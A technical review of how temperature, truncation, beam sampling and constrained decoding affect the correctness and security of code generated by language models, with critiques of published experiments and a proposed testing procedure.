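The same temperature applies to every token in a program, although most tokens leave little room for choice. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation*, call a position with one right token and a long tail of wrong ones a "lock", and a position with several workable continuations a "fork". A higher temperature spreads probability more evenly across the continuations at forks but also makes wrong tokens more likely at locks, so a single temperature has to be a compromise.

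The large majority of positions are locks, at least in Verilog, a language for describing computer chips. *EARL* (2025) measured the entropy of the next-token distribution throughout generated Verilog and found that more than 80% of positions were below 0.15 and a small minority were above 0.6. The uncertain positions were mostly those that govern control or timing.

To estimate how the errors add up, suppose that a program has 200 locks and one decision point, where the secure option has probability 0.3. At each lock the right token has probability 0.999, and 100 wrong tokens share the remaining 0.001 equally. Any wrong token breaks the program, and there is no truncation.

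| Temperature | Secure choice | No error at any lock | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.4% | 100% | 1.4% |
| 0.5 | 15.5% | 100% | 15.5% |
| 0.8 | 25.7% | 98.9% | 25.5% |
| 1.0 | 30.0% | 81.9% | 24.6% |
| 1.2 | 33.0% | 25.7% | 8.5% |

The best temperature here is about 0.9, where 26.5% of programs work and are secure. Raising the temperature from 1.0 to 1.2 makes the secure option 3 percentage points more likely at the decision point but breaks most programs. With 2,000 locks instead of 200, the share of working, secure programs drops to 4% at T = 1 but is still 23% at T = 0.8, so longer programs need lower temperatures. The estimate is too pessimistic in one respect, because a model can sometimes recover from an odd token, for example by using a strange variable name consistently.

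Truncation prevents most of these errors. With top-p 0.95 applied after temperature, the right token is the only one kept at each lock until the temperature reaches about 1.5, so none of the 200 locks can fail. At 1.6, the right token's probability falls to 93%, which is below the threshold, so about 30 wrong tokens are also kept at every lock. Only about 1% of programs then get through all 200 locks without an error. Real locks differ, so the drop would be less sudden, but still steep. Top-p can also remove secure options, because it selects tokens only by their probability. The setting that removes a wrong bracket whose probability is 0.001 also removes a secure call whose probability is 0.04.

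Coding agents show a similar collapse. Roush and colleagues had Qwen3.5-9B fix 100 real software issues, and at T = 1 it solved about a third of them with every truncation rule they tried. At T = 2, it solved none with top-p or top-k because its commands turned into garbled text within a few turns, but it solved 51 with another rule, top-nσ.

Top-nσ keeps the tokens whose logits lie within n standard deviations of the highest logit. Temperature divides the logits and their standard deviation by the same number, so it does not change which tokens are kept. With n = 1, the median number of tokens kept is one, so at least half of the steps are the same as greedy decoding. If a secure token has a probability of 30% and an insecure one has 70%, their logits differ by 0.85, so with n = 1 the secure token is kept only if the standard deviation is at least 0.85.

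The temperature at which errors become common differs between models. When the temperature was raised from 0.7 to 1.3 without truncation, six of the thirteen models La Rosa tested lost 17 to 38 points on a multiple-choice test, mostly because their answers hit the length limit or never reached a conclusion. The other seven lost at most 10 points. Hermes-3 lost half as much as Llama-3.1-8B, although the two share a base model and differ only in later training.

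Tests of individual problems fit this combination of decision points and locks. Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz (*One Temperature to Rule Them All?*, 2026) typically drew 1,500 answers per problem at each of 16 to 38 temperatures, including programs graded with unit tests. Greedy decoding solves a given problem either always or never. For almost every problem it solved, the success rate only fell as the temperature rose, as in the 0.7 case. For problems it never solved, the rate rose to a single peak and then fell, as in the 0.3 case once errors at the locks are counted. The tests measured correctness, not security, but the same arithmetic applies to both.

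Some of the problems that greedy decoding never solved were otherwise easy, and the model solved them most often at a temperature very close to zero. Its first choice was wrong, but a right answer was nearly as probable, so a little randomness was enough to produce it. A secure version that is only slightly less probable than the insecure one would behave the same way.

### Adaptive temperature

An adaptive decoder varies the temperature by position, so it can use a high temperature at forks and a low one at locks. In the estimate above, a temperature of 2 at the decision point and 0 everywhere else would make 39.6% of programs both working and secure, compared with 26.5% for the best fixed temperature, but the decoder would first have to find the decision point, which is difficult.

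*DecoRTL* (Akyash, Azar and Kamali, 2025) adjusts the temperature by token type when generating Verilog. The decoder predicts the type of the next token from the last one, then lowers the temperature by 0.1 before keywords and punctuation and raises it by 0.1 before operators such as `+` and `==`. With a base temperature of 0.7, CodeLlama-7B passed 25.6% of functional tests, compared with 18.5% to 19.2% at fixed temperatures of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. The gain is surprisingly large, since moving the fixed temperature from 0.5 to 0.9 changed the result by less than a point.

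The method wasn't designed for security, and its categories could make code less secure. Akyash and colleagues class `if` as a keyword that needs a low temperature, but the check that insecure code omits often begins with `if`. An equivalent rule for Python or C would make a check that the model rarely writes even rarer. A temperature change of 0.1 also has little effect. Going from 0.7 to 0.8 raises a 30% option only from 23% to 26%.

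Entropy is another possible signal. *AdaDec* (2025) pauses when the entropy passes a threshold chosen for each model and re-ranks the candidate tokens. This could catch a 70/30 choice, which has an entropy of 0.61 nats. But a 96/4 choice has only 0.17, barely above the level that most Verilog tokens stay under, so a decoder triggered by high entropy would usually miss it, even when the option the model favours is insecure.

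*Thyme* (2025) is a system that answers questions about images partly by writing code. During training, it uses a temperature of 1.0 for reasoning in words and switches to 0 for code, because high temperatures made the code unreliable. A coding assistant with this rule would always write the most probable call, so a secure minority option could appear only if the reasoning before it had made it the most probable choice.

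Zhang and colleagues change the model instead of the decoder. They sample programs at a chosen temperature with truncation, then fine-tune the model on these samples without checking whether they work. The tuned model has fewer improbable tokens at locks, where few tokens fit, but keeps several options at forks, where many do. On a test of whether generated code works, Qwen3-30B's score rose from 42.4% to 55.3%, while adjusting the original model's temperature gave at most 43.5%. They did not test security. If truncation removed a secure token from the samples, training on them would probably make that token even less likely.

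These adaptive temperatures all have the same limit when there are two options. Even if a decoder identifies every decision point, raising the temperature there can only bring the probability of a secure minority token close to one half. Raising it above one half requires information about which option is secure.

### What users of hosted models can change

Many users of the leading hosted models can no longer adjust temperature or truncation. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove `temperature` and `top_p` from requests unless the reasoning effort is set to "none". GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't offer that setting, so their users can't adjust sampling at all. GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Terra do offer it, but their users have to turn off reasoning to change the temperature.

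The same restriction applies to the option that returns token probabilities, so outsiders can't see how likely each token is at a decision point while a GPT-6 model is reasoning. For Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* says to leave out `temperature`, `top_p` and `top_k`, and warns that some values cause an error.

A user who gets an error at least learns that the setting isn't available. But OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, ignores all three parameters for Claude Sonnet 5, according to its *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*. A user could run the same prompts at temperatures of 0 and 1, see no difference in security and conclude that temperature doesn't matter, even though neither setting reached the model.

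People who run open-weight models have full control over decoding, including the order of temperature and truncation. It helps to check how the software handles extreme settings. For example, below a temperature of 0.00001, the version of vLLM that Zhang and colleagues used switches to greedy decoding and skips truncation.

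## Choosing temperature and beam search: what the experiments found

Two groups measured how often models produced secure code at different temperatures, and they recommended opposite settings. Lee and colleagues advise a temperature of 0.8 to 1.0, while Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DEEPGUARD*, settled on 0.1. Both could be right, since the effect of temperature depends on whether a model already prefers the secure or the insecure option. But the groups also scored programs differently, and some of the numbers in favour of high temperatures are inconsistent.

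### Evidence for a higher temperature

Lee and colleagues gave 81 Python prompts, covering 13 weakness types, to eight models from 2022 and 2023. Each model wrote one program per prompt at each of six temperatures from 0 to 1, with top-k set to 50 and top-p to 0.95. A program counted as secure if it compiled and static analysers found no weakness in it. The prompts had no unit tests.

For CodeGen2 16B, the share of secure programs rose from 35.80% at temperature 0 to 80.17% at temperature 1. The average rise across the eight models was about 34 points (the paper reports 38.2). With 81 programs, chance can move a single rate by about 10 points either way, which is far too little to explain increases of this size.

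| Model | T = 0 | T = 1 | Mean of the six temperatures | Published pooled rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGen 6B | 27.2% | 42.0% | 38.3% | 33.1% |
| CodeGen2 1B | 42.0% | 72.8% | 58.6% | 53.5% |
| CodeGen2 7B | 30.9% | 63.0% | 48.1% | 50.6% |
| CodeGen2 16B | 35.8% | 80.2% | 62.3% | 67.3% |
| CodeGen2.5 7B | 34.6% | 76.5% | 56.8% | 58.0% |
| CrystalCoder 7B | 27.2% | 63.0% | 46.5% | 45.9% |
| CodeT5+ 6B | 27.2% | 64.2% | 46.9% | 45.9% |
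| CodeLlama 7B | 42.0% | 79.0% | 61.7% | 55.1% |

The last two columns should be identical, because the pooled rate covers the same 486 programs, 81 at each temperature. They differ for all eight models, in both directions, by up to 6.6 points. The 80.17% figure is also impossible with 81 programs, since the closest possible rate is 80.25% (65 out of 81). The paper is also inconsistent about which weaknesses respond to temperature. In the main text, injection flaws show the largest gains (42.1 points) and hard-coded credentials show small ones (19.8), but an appendix describes injection prompts as stable and hard-coded credentials as more sensitive. These errors are too small to cancel a 44-point rise, but they are a reason not to rely on the exact numbers.

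### Broken programs at temperature 0

The score counts a program that doesn't compile as a failure, just like an insecure one. Small, old models often get stuck repeating the same lines under greedy decoding, so part of the rise from T = 0 to T = 1 could come from the models writing fewer broken programs.

The published compilation rates cannot rule this out, because they pool all six temperatures. Across those temperatures, 64 of CodeGen2 16B's 486 programs failed to compile. At T = 0, 52 of its 81 programs did not count as secure. All 52 could be among the 64 that failed to compile, in which case every program that compiled at T = 0 was secure.

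The rise is also too large for the simplest version of the frequency explanation. Suppose each program depends on a single choice between a secure and an insecure token, and greedy decoding makes the secure choice for a share g of the prompts. On the remaining prompts, the secure token's probability stays below one half at every temperature. The overall secure share therefore cannot exceed

g + (1 − g)/2 = (1 + g)/2

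For CodeGen2 16B, g is 0.358 and the limit is 67.9%, about 12 points below the observed rate. Five of the eight models exceed their limit, three of them by 8 points or more. A model could exceed its limit if secure code can be written in many ways, if the model has many opportunities to start a check, or if its greedy output is broken.

Lee and colleagues expected readers to find the effect surprisingly large, so they give several reasons to believe it. It appears in all eight models, and it held when they repeated key experiments with five random seeds. But greedy decoding doesn't use the seed, so any fault in its output would recur in every run. They also say the effect persists when they control for compilation. That is the right check, but they give no figures for it. A table of compilation rates at each temperature would have been more convincing.

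They also measured how varied the code was by dividing the number of different words by the total number of words. This ratio rose from 0.42 at T = 0 to 0.67 at T = 1, and its correlation with security was 0.73. They conclude that more varied code reproduces fewer vulnerabilities. However, code that repeats itself until it hits the length limit would also have a low ratio, so such repetition could also explain the correlation.

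Their best evidence concerns secure ways of calling a library that occur in under 5% of the training data. In 1,000 samples per temperature, these patterns rose from 12.4% at T = 0 to 28.7% at T = 1, as one would expect if sampling reaches less common secure options. But it is unclear which training data they counted, because the only dataset they describe is the one they assembled for tuning, and the eight models had already been trained on other data.

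They reviewed 200 outputs from T = 1 by hand and judged that 94.5% did what the prompt intended. Without a matching review at T = 0, this doesn't show how temperature affected whether the code worked. The figure is also surprisingly high, since the untuned models solved only 10% to 35% of problems at the first attempt on HumanEval, a standard set of Python problems with unit tests. The security prompts are probably easier than HumanEval, and a human reviewer is probably more lenient than a unit test.

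### Evidence for a lower temperature

Huang and colleagues used a stricter test, in which a program counted as a success only if it passed both unit tests and a CodeQL security check. They trained Seed-Coder-8B, an open-weight model, on 803 pairs of vulnerable and fixed programs and steered it towards secure tokens during decoding. The model then wrote 100 programs for each of 18 scenarios in Python and C, with top-p at 0.95.

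| Temperature | Working | Working and secure | Secure share of working programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 77.65% | 68.94% | 88.79% |
| 0.4 | 82.24% | 74.71% | 90.84% |
| 0.1 | 86.59% | 80.71% | 93.21% |

Lowering the temperature from 0.8 to 0.1 raised the joint score by 11.77 points. About two thirds of this gain came from more programs working, which would have added about 8 points even if the secure share of working programs had stayed at 88.79%. The other 4 points came from an increase in that share.

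Huang and colleagues attribute the result to low temperature keeping the model from sampling improbable and "often vulnerable" continuations. The other group gives the opposite explanation, that the improbable code is the secure code. Either could be true of a particular model and prompt, and Huang and colleagues did not examine their model's improbable continuations.

The experiment has only 18 scenarios, so one scenario going from always secure to never secure would change the score by 5.6 points. The experiment also varied the temperature only for the trained and steered model, so it doesn't show whether the original Seed-Coder-8B would have benefited from a change in temperature too.

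In their other results, five models without any security training produced working and secure code 57% to 70% of the time at a temperature of 0.1. The eight older models in the table above succeeded only 27% to 42% of the time at T = 0, although their programs just had to compile and pass the analysers. Different prompts and weaker models may account for much of this difference, but the gap adds to the suspicion that something other than security went wrong at T = 0.

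### Checks at more than one temperature

Two further studies varied the temperature to check whether a different finding depended on it. Sternfeld and colleagues mostly tested tiny prompt changes with greedy decoding, then repeated the tests at T = 0.8 with ten completions per prompt. The changes affected a similar number of weakness types, so the variety from sampling did not protect the models from typos.

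Wang, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Prompt Poisoning Code?*, studied prompts that never mention security but differ in how clearly they specify the task. Across ten models, the rate of access-control flaws among working programs rose from 13.59% with the clearest prompts to 49.84% with the vaguest. Varying the temperature for GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B changed the vulnerability rates, but vaguer prompts still produced vulnerable code more often. Three language models judged by majority vote whether each program worked and whether it was vulnerable, so the exact rates are less reliable than the trend.

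The two studies suggest that no temperature setting will remove the problem caused by poorly specified prompts, although neither study was designed to find the safest temperature.

### Can both results be right?

The two recommendations could both be right if sampling helps when the insecure version is the most probable output, and a low temperature helps once training has made the secure version the most probable. This inference follows from how temperature changes the probabilities, but neither group tested it.

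This explanation fits the DeepGuard result well, but it fits the other experiment less well because Lee and colleagues also tested models with security training. They tuned each of their eight models on 140,668 Python examples that had passed their security checks. Prompt tuning, which trains a few artificial tokens placed before the input, worked best. If tuning had made the secure version the most probable one, the tuned models should have done better at T = 0 and gained less from sampling.

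Six of the eight prompt-tuned models did worse at T = 0 than the same models without tuning. From T = 0 to T = 1 they gained 53 points on average, compared with 34 for the untuned models. The tuned CodeGen2.5 rose from 27.16% to 86.42%. Perhaps the tuning spread probability over many secure wordings without making any one of them the most likely. It seems at least as likely that the tuned models produced even more broken code under greedy decoding.

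A proper test would run one model before and after security training on the same prompts at several temperatures, and check the output with unit tests and security tests. Before training, a higher temperature should raise the share of working programs that are secure on prompts where the model favours the insecure version, but after training it should lower that share on prompts where the model has switched to favouring the secure one. Separately counting the programs that don't run at each temperature would show how much of any change comes from broken output.

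Experimenters would do better to sort the prompts by the model's probabilities at the decision point than by whether the greedy program is secure, and to compare two temperatures above 0, such as 0.2 and 0.8, rather than greedy decoding with sampling. If they sort by the greedy program and use greedy decoding as the baseline, a prompt with an insecure greedy program starts at 0% secure and can only improve, and one with a secure greedy program starts at 100% and can only get worse, so the expected pattern would appear whatever the cause. For missing checks, they would have to estimate the secure share from a separate batch of samples at T = 1.

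### Beam sampling against nucleus sampling

Beam sampling, like lowering the temperature, favours probable programs. In 2024, Fu and colleagues compared nucleus sampling (T = 0.4, top-p 0.95) with beam sampling, which kept 25 partial programs at a time. They ran seven open models on their 91 prompts, with ten completions per prompt, and repeated the experiment with ten random seeds. The last two columns here show the working-and-secure rate divided by the working rate.

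| Model | Working, nucleus | Working, beam | Working and secure, nucleus | Working and secure, beam | Secure share of working, nucleus | Secure share of working, beam |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGen-2.7B | 49.9% | 61.4% | 26.1% | 33.8% | 52% | 55% |
| CodeGen with SVEN | 43.0% | 55.2% | 29.1% | 36.3% | 68% | 66% |
| StarCoder2-3B | 70.8% | 77.6% | 38.9% | 46.1% | 55% | 59% |
| CodeGemma-7B | 73.9% | 78.4% | 43.6% | 50.5% | 59% | 64% |
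| Llama3-8B | 74.4% | 82.2% | 46.5% | 49.9% | 63% | 61% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-33B | 78.8% | 80.7% | 46.5% | 46.6% | 59% | 58% |
| CodeLlama-34B | 75.5% | 81.7% | 44.5% | 49.0% | 59% | 60% |

Beam sampling had the higher secure-pass@1 on six of the seven models and tied on DeepSeek-Coder. Most of the gain came from more of the programs working. The share of working programs that were secure rose in four models and fell in three, mostly by a few percentage points.

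The paper's own measure of security among working programs, secure@1-pass, fell in all seven models with beam sampling, by 11 points for SVEN. But the measure counts tasks with no working program as zero, and beam sampling probably produces more such tasks because the ten programs it writes for each task resemble each other. DeepSeek-Coder's results support this. With beam sampling, its secure@1-pass is 47.4%, hardly above its secure-pass@1 of 46.6%. The two can be this close only if nearly all ten programs worked whenever at least one was both working and secure. With nucleus sampling, the gap is almost 10 points.

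The comparison tested nucleus sampling at only one temperature. In the DeepGuard test, lowering the temperature from 0.4 to 0.1 raised the share of working programs by more than 4 percentage points, so a lower temperature might have narrowed the gap without the computation needed to extend 25 programs at once.

The result also doesn't apply to ordinary beam search. Fu and colleagues say this method often returned a single incorrect or vulnerable program, so they added randomness. They publish no rates for ordinary beam search. Its bias towards short programs may also make it leave out checks.

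### Invented package names

Models sometimes generate code that imports packages that don't exist, which can be dangerous even if the code has no known weaknesses. If an attacker registers one of those names in a public package index and uploads malicious code under it, anyone who installs the "missing" package runs the attacker's code.

Temperature probably affects invented package names differently from the choice between `load` and `safe_load`. Once a model has started a package name, few continuations lead to a real package, so higher temperatures should produce more invented names, and more varied ones. But if the most probable name is invented, greedy decoding gives that same name to everyone who uses the prompt, and an attacker needs to register only one package. These are inferences from how decoding works, and measuring the size of the effects would require counting invented names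 at several temperatures.

Compiling a Python program doesn't reveal that an imported package is missing, because Python looks for packages only when the program runs. Some of the programs that Lee and colleagues counted as secure at T = 1 could contain such imports. A unit test would normally catch them, since the program stops at the failed import.

### Choosing a setting for your own prompts

Because results depend so much on the model and the prompts, the best guide is a test on one's own tasks. Lee and colleagues suggest using 100 to 200 prompts, which is reasonable. They also say that rates settle to within 2 percentage points after 50 samples, which is far too optimistic. At a rate near 50%, 50 independent samples give a margin of error of 14 points, and reducing it to 2 points takes about 2,400 samples.

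A test set can start with 200 prompts from real work in which a security mistake is possible, kept in the users' own wording even when it is vague. Each prompt needs a unit test and a security test, and 100 of the prompts are set aside.

On the other 100 prompts, a tester can generate ten programs per prompt at temperatures of, say, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 1.0, and one per prompt with greedy decoding, for a total of 4,100 programs. The model version, top-p and length limit need to stay fixed, and the tester needs to record whether the software truncates before or after it applies the temperature. For every setting, the tester can count the programs that run, that work, and that work and are secure, as well as any imports of unknown packages. If many greedy programs don't run, it helps to read some of them before drawing conclusions about security.

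To compare two settings, subtract their secure-pass@1 on each prompt and average the differences. Extra prompts are worth more than extra programs per prompt, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose that both settings succeed about half the time on every prompt, and that the true difference between them varies across prompts with a standard deviation of 20 points. The average difference then has these margins of error:

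| Prompts | Programs per prompt | Programs per setting | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 100 | ±14 points |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | ±6 points |
| 100 | 100 | 10,000 | ±4 points |
| 200 | 10 | 2,000 | ±4 points |

The best-scoring of five settings will look a little better than it is, because its score is partly luck. Comparing it with the current setting on the 100 prompts set aside gives a fairer result, and takes another 2,000 programs if both use sampling. If the difference is smaller than the margin, the test gives no security reason to change the temperature, and the choice can be based on which setting produces a larger share of working programs.

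One prompt can become much worse with little effect on the average, so checking each prompt separately is also useful. With ten programs per setting, only large changes are detectable. Under Fisher's exact test, a common test for small counts, the difference between 0 and 5 secure programs out of 10 is significant (p = 0.03), but the difference between 0 and 4 is not (p = 0.09). With 100 prompts, a few will also look significant by chance. Sternfeld and colleagues combined this test with the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the proportion of false alarms among the differences it flags. Generating 50 more programs for each suspicious prompt is a simple way to check whether the change is real.

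The whole test needs repeating when the model changes, even if only by fine-tuning, because further training can change which version of the code is most probable.

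## Forcing security conditions while the code is written

Temperature, truncation and beam search use only the model's probabilities, so they can't favour a secure option for being secure. Constrained decoding adds that information. Someone states conditions φ₁ to φ_C, and the decoder looks for a program y that is probable given the prompt x and meets all of them:

y = Gen(P(y | x)), such that y satisfies φᵢ for every i

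The usual method, described in *Mitigating Errors in LLM-Generated Web API Invocations* (2026), adds a checker to the decoding loop. At each step, the checker marks every token in the vocabulary that would break a condition. The decoder sets the probability of those tokens to zero, rescales the rest and samples as usual. The model and the prompt stay the same.

### Blocking one call and requiring another

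Fu and colleagues applied this idea to security in 2024 by requiring some phrases to appear in the program (positive constraints) and banning others (negative constraints). For their deserialization prompts, the program must contain `yaml.safe_load` and must not contain `yaml.load`.

In the YAML example, blocking `yaml.load` removes the 0.70 probability on `load`, and rescaling raises `safe` from 0.25 to 0.25/0.30, or 83%. No temperature could raise it that far. The other 17% goes to tokens that may start harmless code, broken code or another dangerous call, such as PyYAML's `yaml.unsafe_load`, which the blocked phrase doesn't cover. The block also rules out a secure call, `yaml.load(blob, Loader=yaml.SafeLoader)`.

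A more precise rule would allow `SafeLoader` and block only the bare call and `Loader=yaml.Loader`, but the mask would then act only after the decoder had written `load`. In the earlier table, the four complete calls have probabilities of 0.40 for the bare call, 0.22 for `safe_load`, 0.12 for `SafeLoader` and 0.07 for `Loader`. If these are the only possible outputs, the model gives `safe_load` 65% of the probability of a secure call and `SafeLoader` 35%. Under the mask, the decoder still starts with `load` 73% of the time and then has to finish with `SafeLoader`, so the share of `safe_load` falls to 27%.

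Both calls are secure, so the shift does no harm here. But *Correctness-Guaranteed Code Generation via Constrained Decoding* (2025) notes that constrained decoding in general can distort the model's distribution. In other programs, the mask may allow only an ending that makes no sense at that point.

Masking alone is a poor way to enforce a positive constraint. A mask could allow only `safe` at the decision point, but the decoder would first have to find that point. It could instead block the end of the program until `yaml.safe_load` appears, but the model might keep writing without ever producing it. A positive constraint alone would also accept a program that uses `yaml.safe_load` on one file and `yaml.load` on another.

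### Constrained beam sampling

Fu and colleagues' main method tries the required phrase in many places and keeps the most plausible results. At each step, it extends 25 partial programs by sampling from the model, avoiding tokens that might lead to a blocked phrase. It also creates candidates by forcing in the next token of a required phrase. It then groups all the candidates by how much of the required phrases they contain, and picks the most probable from each group until it has 25 again.

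The groups are necessary because forced tokens are often improbable. Suppose that `yaml.safe_load` consists of the tokens `yaml.`, `safe` and `_load`. Forcing `safe` at the decision point lowers a candidate's log-probability by 1.39 nats, while forcing `yaml.` into the middle of an unrelated line might lower it by 10. In a single ranking, both candidates could fall below those without forced tokens and be dropped. Within a group, the search ranks a candidate only against others that have made the same progress, so it tends to keep the ones with the phrase in a sensible place. The model's probabilities then mostly affect where the secure call appears, and have much less effect on whether it appears.

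Some programs still finish without meeting the conditions. Fu and colleagues kept generating until they had ten compliant programs for a prompt or had made 100 attempts, and they scored a prompt as zero if no program complied. Some of the improvement may therefore come from discarding the programs that failed, and they did not test ordinary beam sampling with the same filter. They acknowledge that regeneration takes more time but don't say how much, and a difficult prompt could require generating ten times as many programs.

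### Writing a bounds check as a condition

Every condition in the study is a fixed phrase or a template. Several of the C prompts ask for a function that returns the array element at an index the user supplies, or −1 if the index is out of bounds. The template for the check is

`if ({i} >= 0 && {i} < {size})`

and the names of the index and the size come from the prompt. For a function that starts with `int get(int *array, int len, int index)`, the required phrase is `if (index >= 0 && index < len)`. Here are two function bodies that contain it:

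```c
/* secure: checks, then reads */
if (index >= 0 && index < len) { return array[index]; }
return -1;

/* insecure: reads, then checks */
int value = array[index];
if (index >= 0 && index < len) { return value; }
return -1;
```

The insecure version reads memory outside the array before it checks the index. It still meets the condition and would probably pass a unit test, since an out-of-bounds read often causes no visible error.

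Some of the other published conditions are even weaker. One task is to write code that copies memory without writing past the end of the destination, and its only condition is that `memcpy` appears. But `memcpy` is safe only if the program passes it the right length. For the archive-unpacking task, the required phrase is `os.path.isfile`, which checks whether a file exists, not whether its path stays inside the target folder. The negative constraints for SQL injection block three common ways of inserting a variable into a string but omit Python's f-strings, which are just as dangerous in a query.

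### The results from 2024

Despite these gaps, the conditions improved security considerably. The table compares constrained beam sampling with ordinary beam sampling. The last column is the share of working programs that were also secure.

| Model | Working, constrained | Change | Working and secure, constrained | Change | Secure share of working, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGen-2.7B | 61.1% | −0.3 | 51.3% | +17.5 | 55% → 84% |
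| CodeGen with SVEN | 54.2% | −1.0 | 46.3% | +10.0 | 66% → 85% |
| StarCoder2-3B | 70.8% | −6.8 | 59.6% | +13.4 | 59% → 84% |
| CodeGemma-7B | 76.2% | −2.2 | 59.3% | +8.9 | 64% → 78% |
| Llama3-8B | 72.2% | −10.0 | 58.5% | +8.6 | 61% → 81% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-33B | 71.9% | −8.8 | 58.0% | +11.4 | 58% → 81% |
| CodeLlama-34B | 69.8% | −11.8 | 60.9% | +11.9 | 60% → 87% |

Adding constraints improved all six open models, as well as CodeGen with SVEN's security prefix. In the main comparison, CodeGen scored 51.25% with constraints and SVEN scored 36.3% without them. Using both gave 46.3%, less than constraints alone.

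Switching from nucleus sampling to beam sampling had mainly produced more working programs. Constraints made working programs much more likely to be secure, but the share of working programs fell in every model, by up to 12 points. Some of that fall may come from prompts where no program met the constraints, since those count as zero for working code too. Model size mattered surprisingly little, with StarCoder2-3B and CodeLlama-34B only about a point apart, which makes sense if the security knowledge comes from the constraints.

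The paper's comparison with GPT-4 is unfair because the constraints often contained the answer to the security part of the prompt, and GPT-4 had no such help. Six of the seven constrained models beat GPT-4, which produced working and secure code 47.45% of the time. A fairer test would have added "use `yaml.safe_load`, not `yaml.load`" to GPT-4's prompt.

On 58 prompts covering weakness types outside SVEN's training data, SVEN scored 27.9%, while CodeGen with constraints scored 44.3%. Constrained decoding needs no training data, but a person had to write suitable conditions for these prompts too, so this comparison has the same problem.

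Fu and colleagues say that an undergraduate security course teaches enough to write the conditions. That seems right for their benchmark, where each prompt targets a known weakness. In ordinary use, someone has to notice the risk first, and a developer who knows that a line needs `yaml.safe_load` can type it themselves. Constraints are more useful as rules that a team writes once and applies to every prompt. Negative constraints suit this well, because a team can ban `yaml.load` everywhere. A bounds check is harder to require everywhere, because it has to name the right variables and appear in the right place in each function.

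### Judging a program that isn't finished

Conditions on what a program does would be better than conditions on its wording, but they are hard to check during left-to-right generation. Before allowing a token, the checker has to determine whether the partial program could still become acceptable, which is nearly always true of a program that hasn't yet sanitized the user's input. So a rule that requires sanitization takes effect only when the model is about to pass the unsanitized input to a command. The decoder can then block that call, but it can't go back and add the missing step.

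Grammar and type rules fit this process better. The type-aware method in *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (2026) draws a token and keeps it only if the code so far can still be completed as a well-typed program. Package names also fit, because a checker can compare a partial name with a list of real packages. *PackMonitor* (2026) monitors decoding to prevent invented package names, but a real package can still be malicious.

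These rules mostly prevent broken code, not insecure code. The line `yaml.load(blob, Loader=yaml.Loader)` is grammatical, has the right types and runs, but it is unsafe on untrusted input. Valid code can also fail to do its job. In *Constrained Code Generation with Diffusion Language Models* (Shao, Cardei and colleagues, 2026), a grammar constraint raised the share of Dream 7B's C++ programs that compiled from 40.2% to 70.7%, but the share that passed the tests rose only from 10.4% to 11.0%.

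### Running an analyser after every line

A decoder that can go back and rewrite code is less affected by the partial-program problem. In *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (2026), Lunghi, Djire and colleagues ran the static analyser Semgrep each time a model finished a line. When Semgrep raised an alert, their software deleted the flagged line and everything after it, added the alert and a recommended fix to the user's message, and let the model continue. If the same alert recurred, the model started again from the beginning. The software allowed up to five of these rollbacks per program.

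This is guidance rather than a hard constraint, because it blocks no tokens and the model can ignore the alert. Its success depends on how well the model can turn an alert into a fix. On RiskyPy, a set of 73 Python tasks, guidance raised DeepSeek-V4.1-flash's share of programs that both worked and were secure from 52.5% to 64.4%. Two older Qwen2.5 models, with 14 and 72 billion parameters, did not improve significantly. For example, the larger Qwen model often failed to replace `pickle`, a Python storage format that can run hidden code. Of 14 programs with that alert, it fixed three and broke six, whereas DeepSeek fixed seven of 12 and broke two.

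The DeepSeek result has some weaknesses. The share of working programs fell from 96.3% to 82.2%. The security verdicts came from a language model, and the two human experts who checked them agreed with each other on only 33 of 50 programs. RiskyPy is also the most favourable benchmark for this method, because its designers chose tasks where analysers flag typical solutions.

On SecEvalPlus, a more varied set of tasks, analysers flagged at most 5.6% of the programs that worked but were insecure, so guidance had little to act on. False alarms were a bigger problem on BaxBench, where the task requires a web server to accept outside connections. Semgrep flags the setting that allows this, and the models removed it in 79 of 83 cases, even though the prompt told them to put the task first. DeepSeek's share of programs that were both working and secure fell from 38.9% to 28.6%.

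Guidance used 0.9 to 1.9 times as many output tokens as ordinary generation. When DeepSeek instead criticised and rewrote its own programs without an analyser, it did almost as well on RiskyPy, at 63.5%, but used 18 times as many tokens as ordinary generation. The analyser's main benefit may therefore be that it locates the problem with fewer tokens. However, guidance adds more delay than the token counts suggest, because stopping after every line made generation 3 to 10 times slower with DeepSeek's fast API.

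The measured benefit also depends on how the code is graded. Lunghi and colleagues used RiskyPy to test four analyser-guided methods on three models. All 12 combinations improved significantly when the measure was working programs that the analysers no longer flagged, but only two did when the measure was the independent judge's verdicts. A study that uses the same analyser to guide the model and grade its code will therefore probably exaggerate the benefit.

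Even an independent analyser makes many mistakes. *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation* (Firouzi and Ghafari, 2026) compared two analysers with human verdicts on 1,080 generated programs. Semgrep matched the human verdict 65% of the time and CodeQL 61%. If each tool had labelled the same number of programs secure but chosen them at random, the matches would have been about 52% and 57%. CodeQL was one of the two graders in the 2024 constrained decoding experiments, so the exact rates there are uncertain too.

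### Revising the whole program at once

Another way around the partial-program problem is to give up left-to-right writing. Fu and colleagues tried this with MuCoLa, a method that other researchers had developed for ordinary text. It starts with a complete sequence of tokens and revises all of them together. The revisions try to lower a quantity called the energy:

E = −log P(y | x) + Σᵢ λᵢ (fᵢ − εᵢ) + Σⱼ λⱼ (εⱼ − fⱼ)

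The first term is low when the program is probable. The sum over i covers the required phrases. Each fᵢ measures how far the program is from containing phrase i, and falls below the threshold εᵢ once the program contains it. The sum over j covers the blocked phrases and has the opposite sign, so it penalises a program that contains one. The weights λ set how much the conditions count relative to probability.

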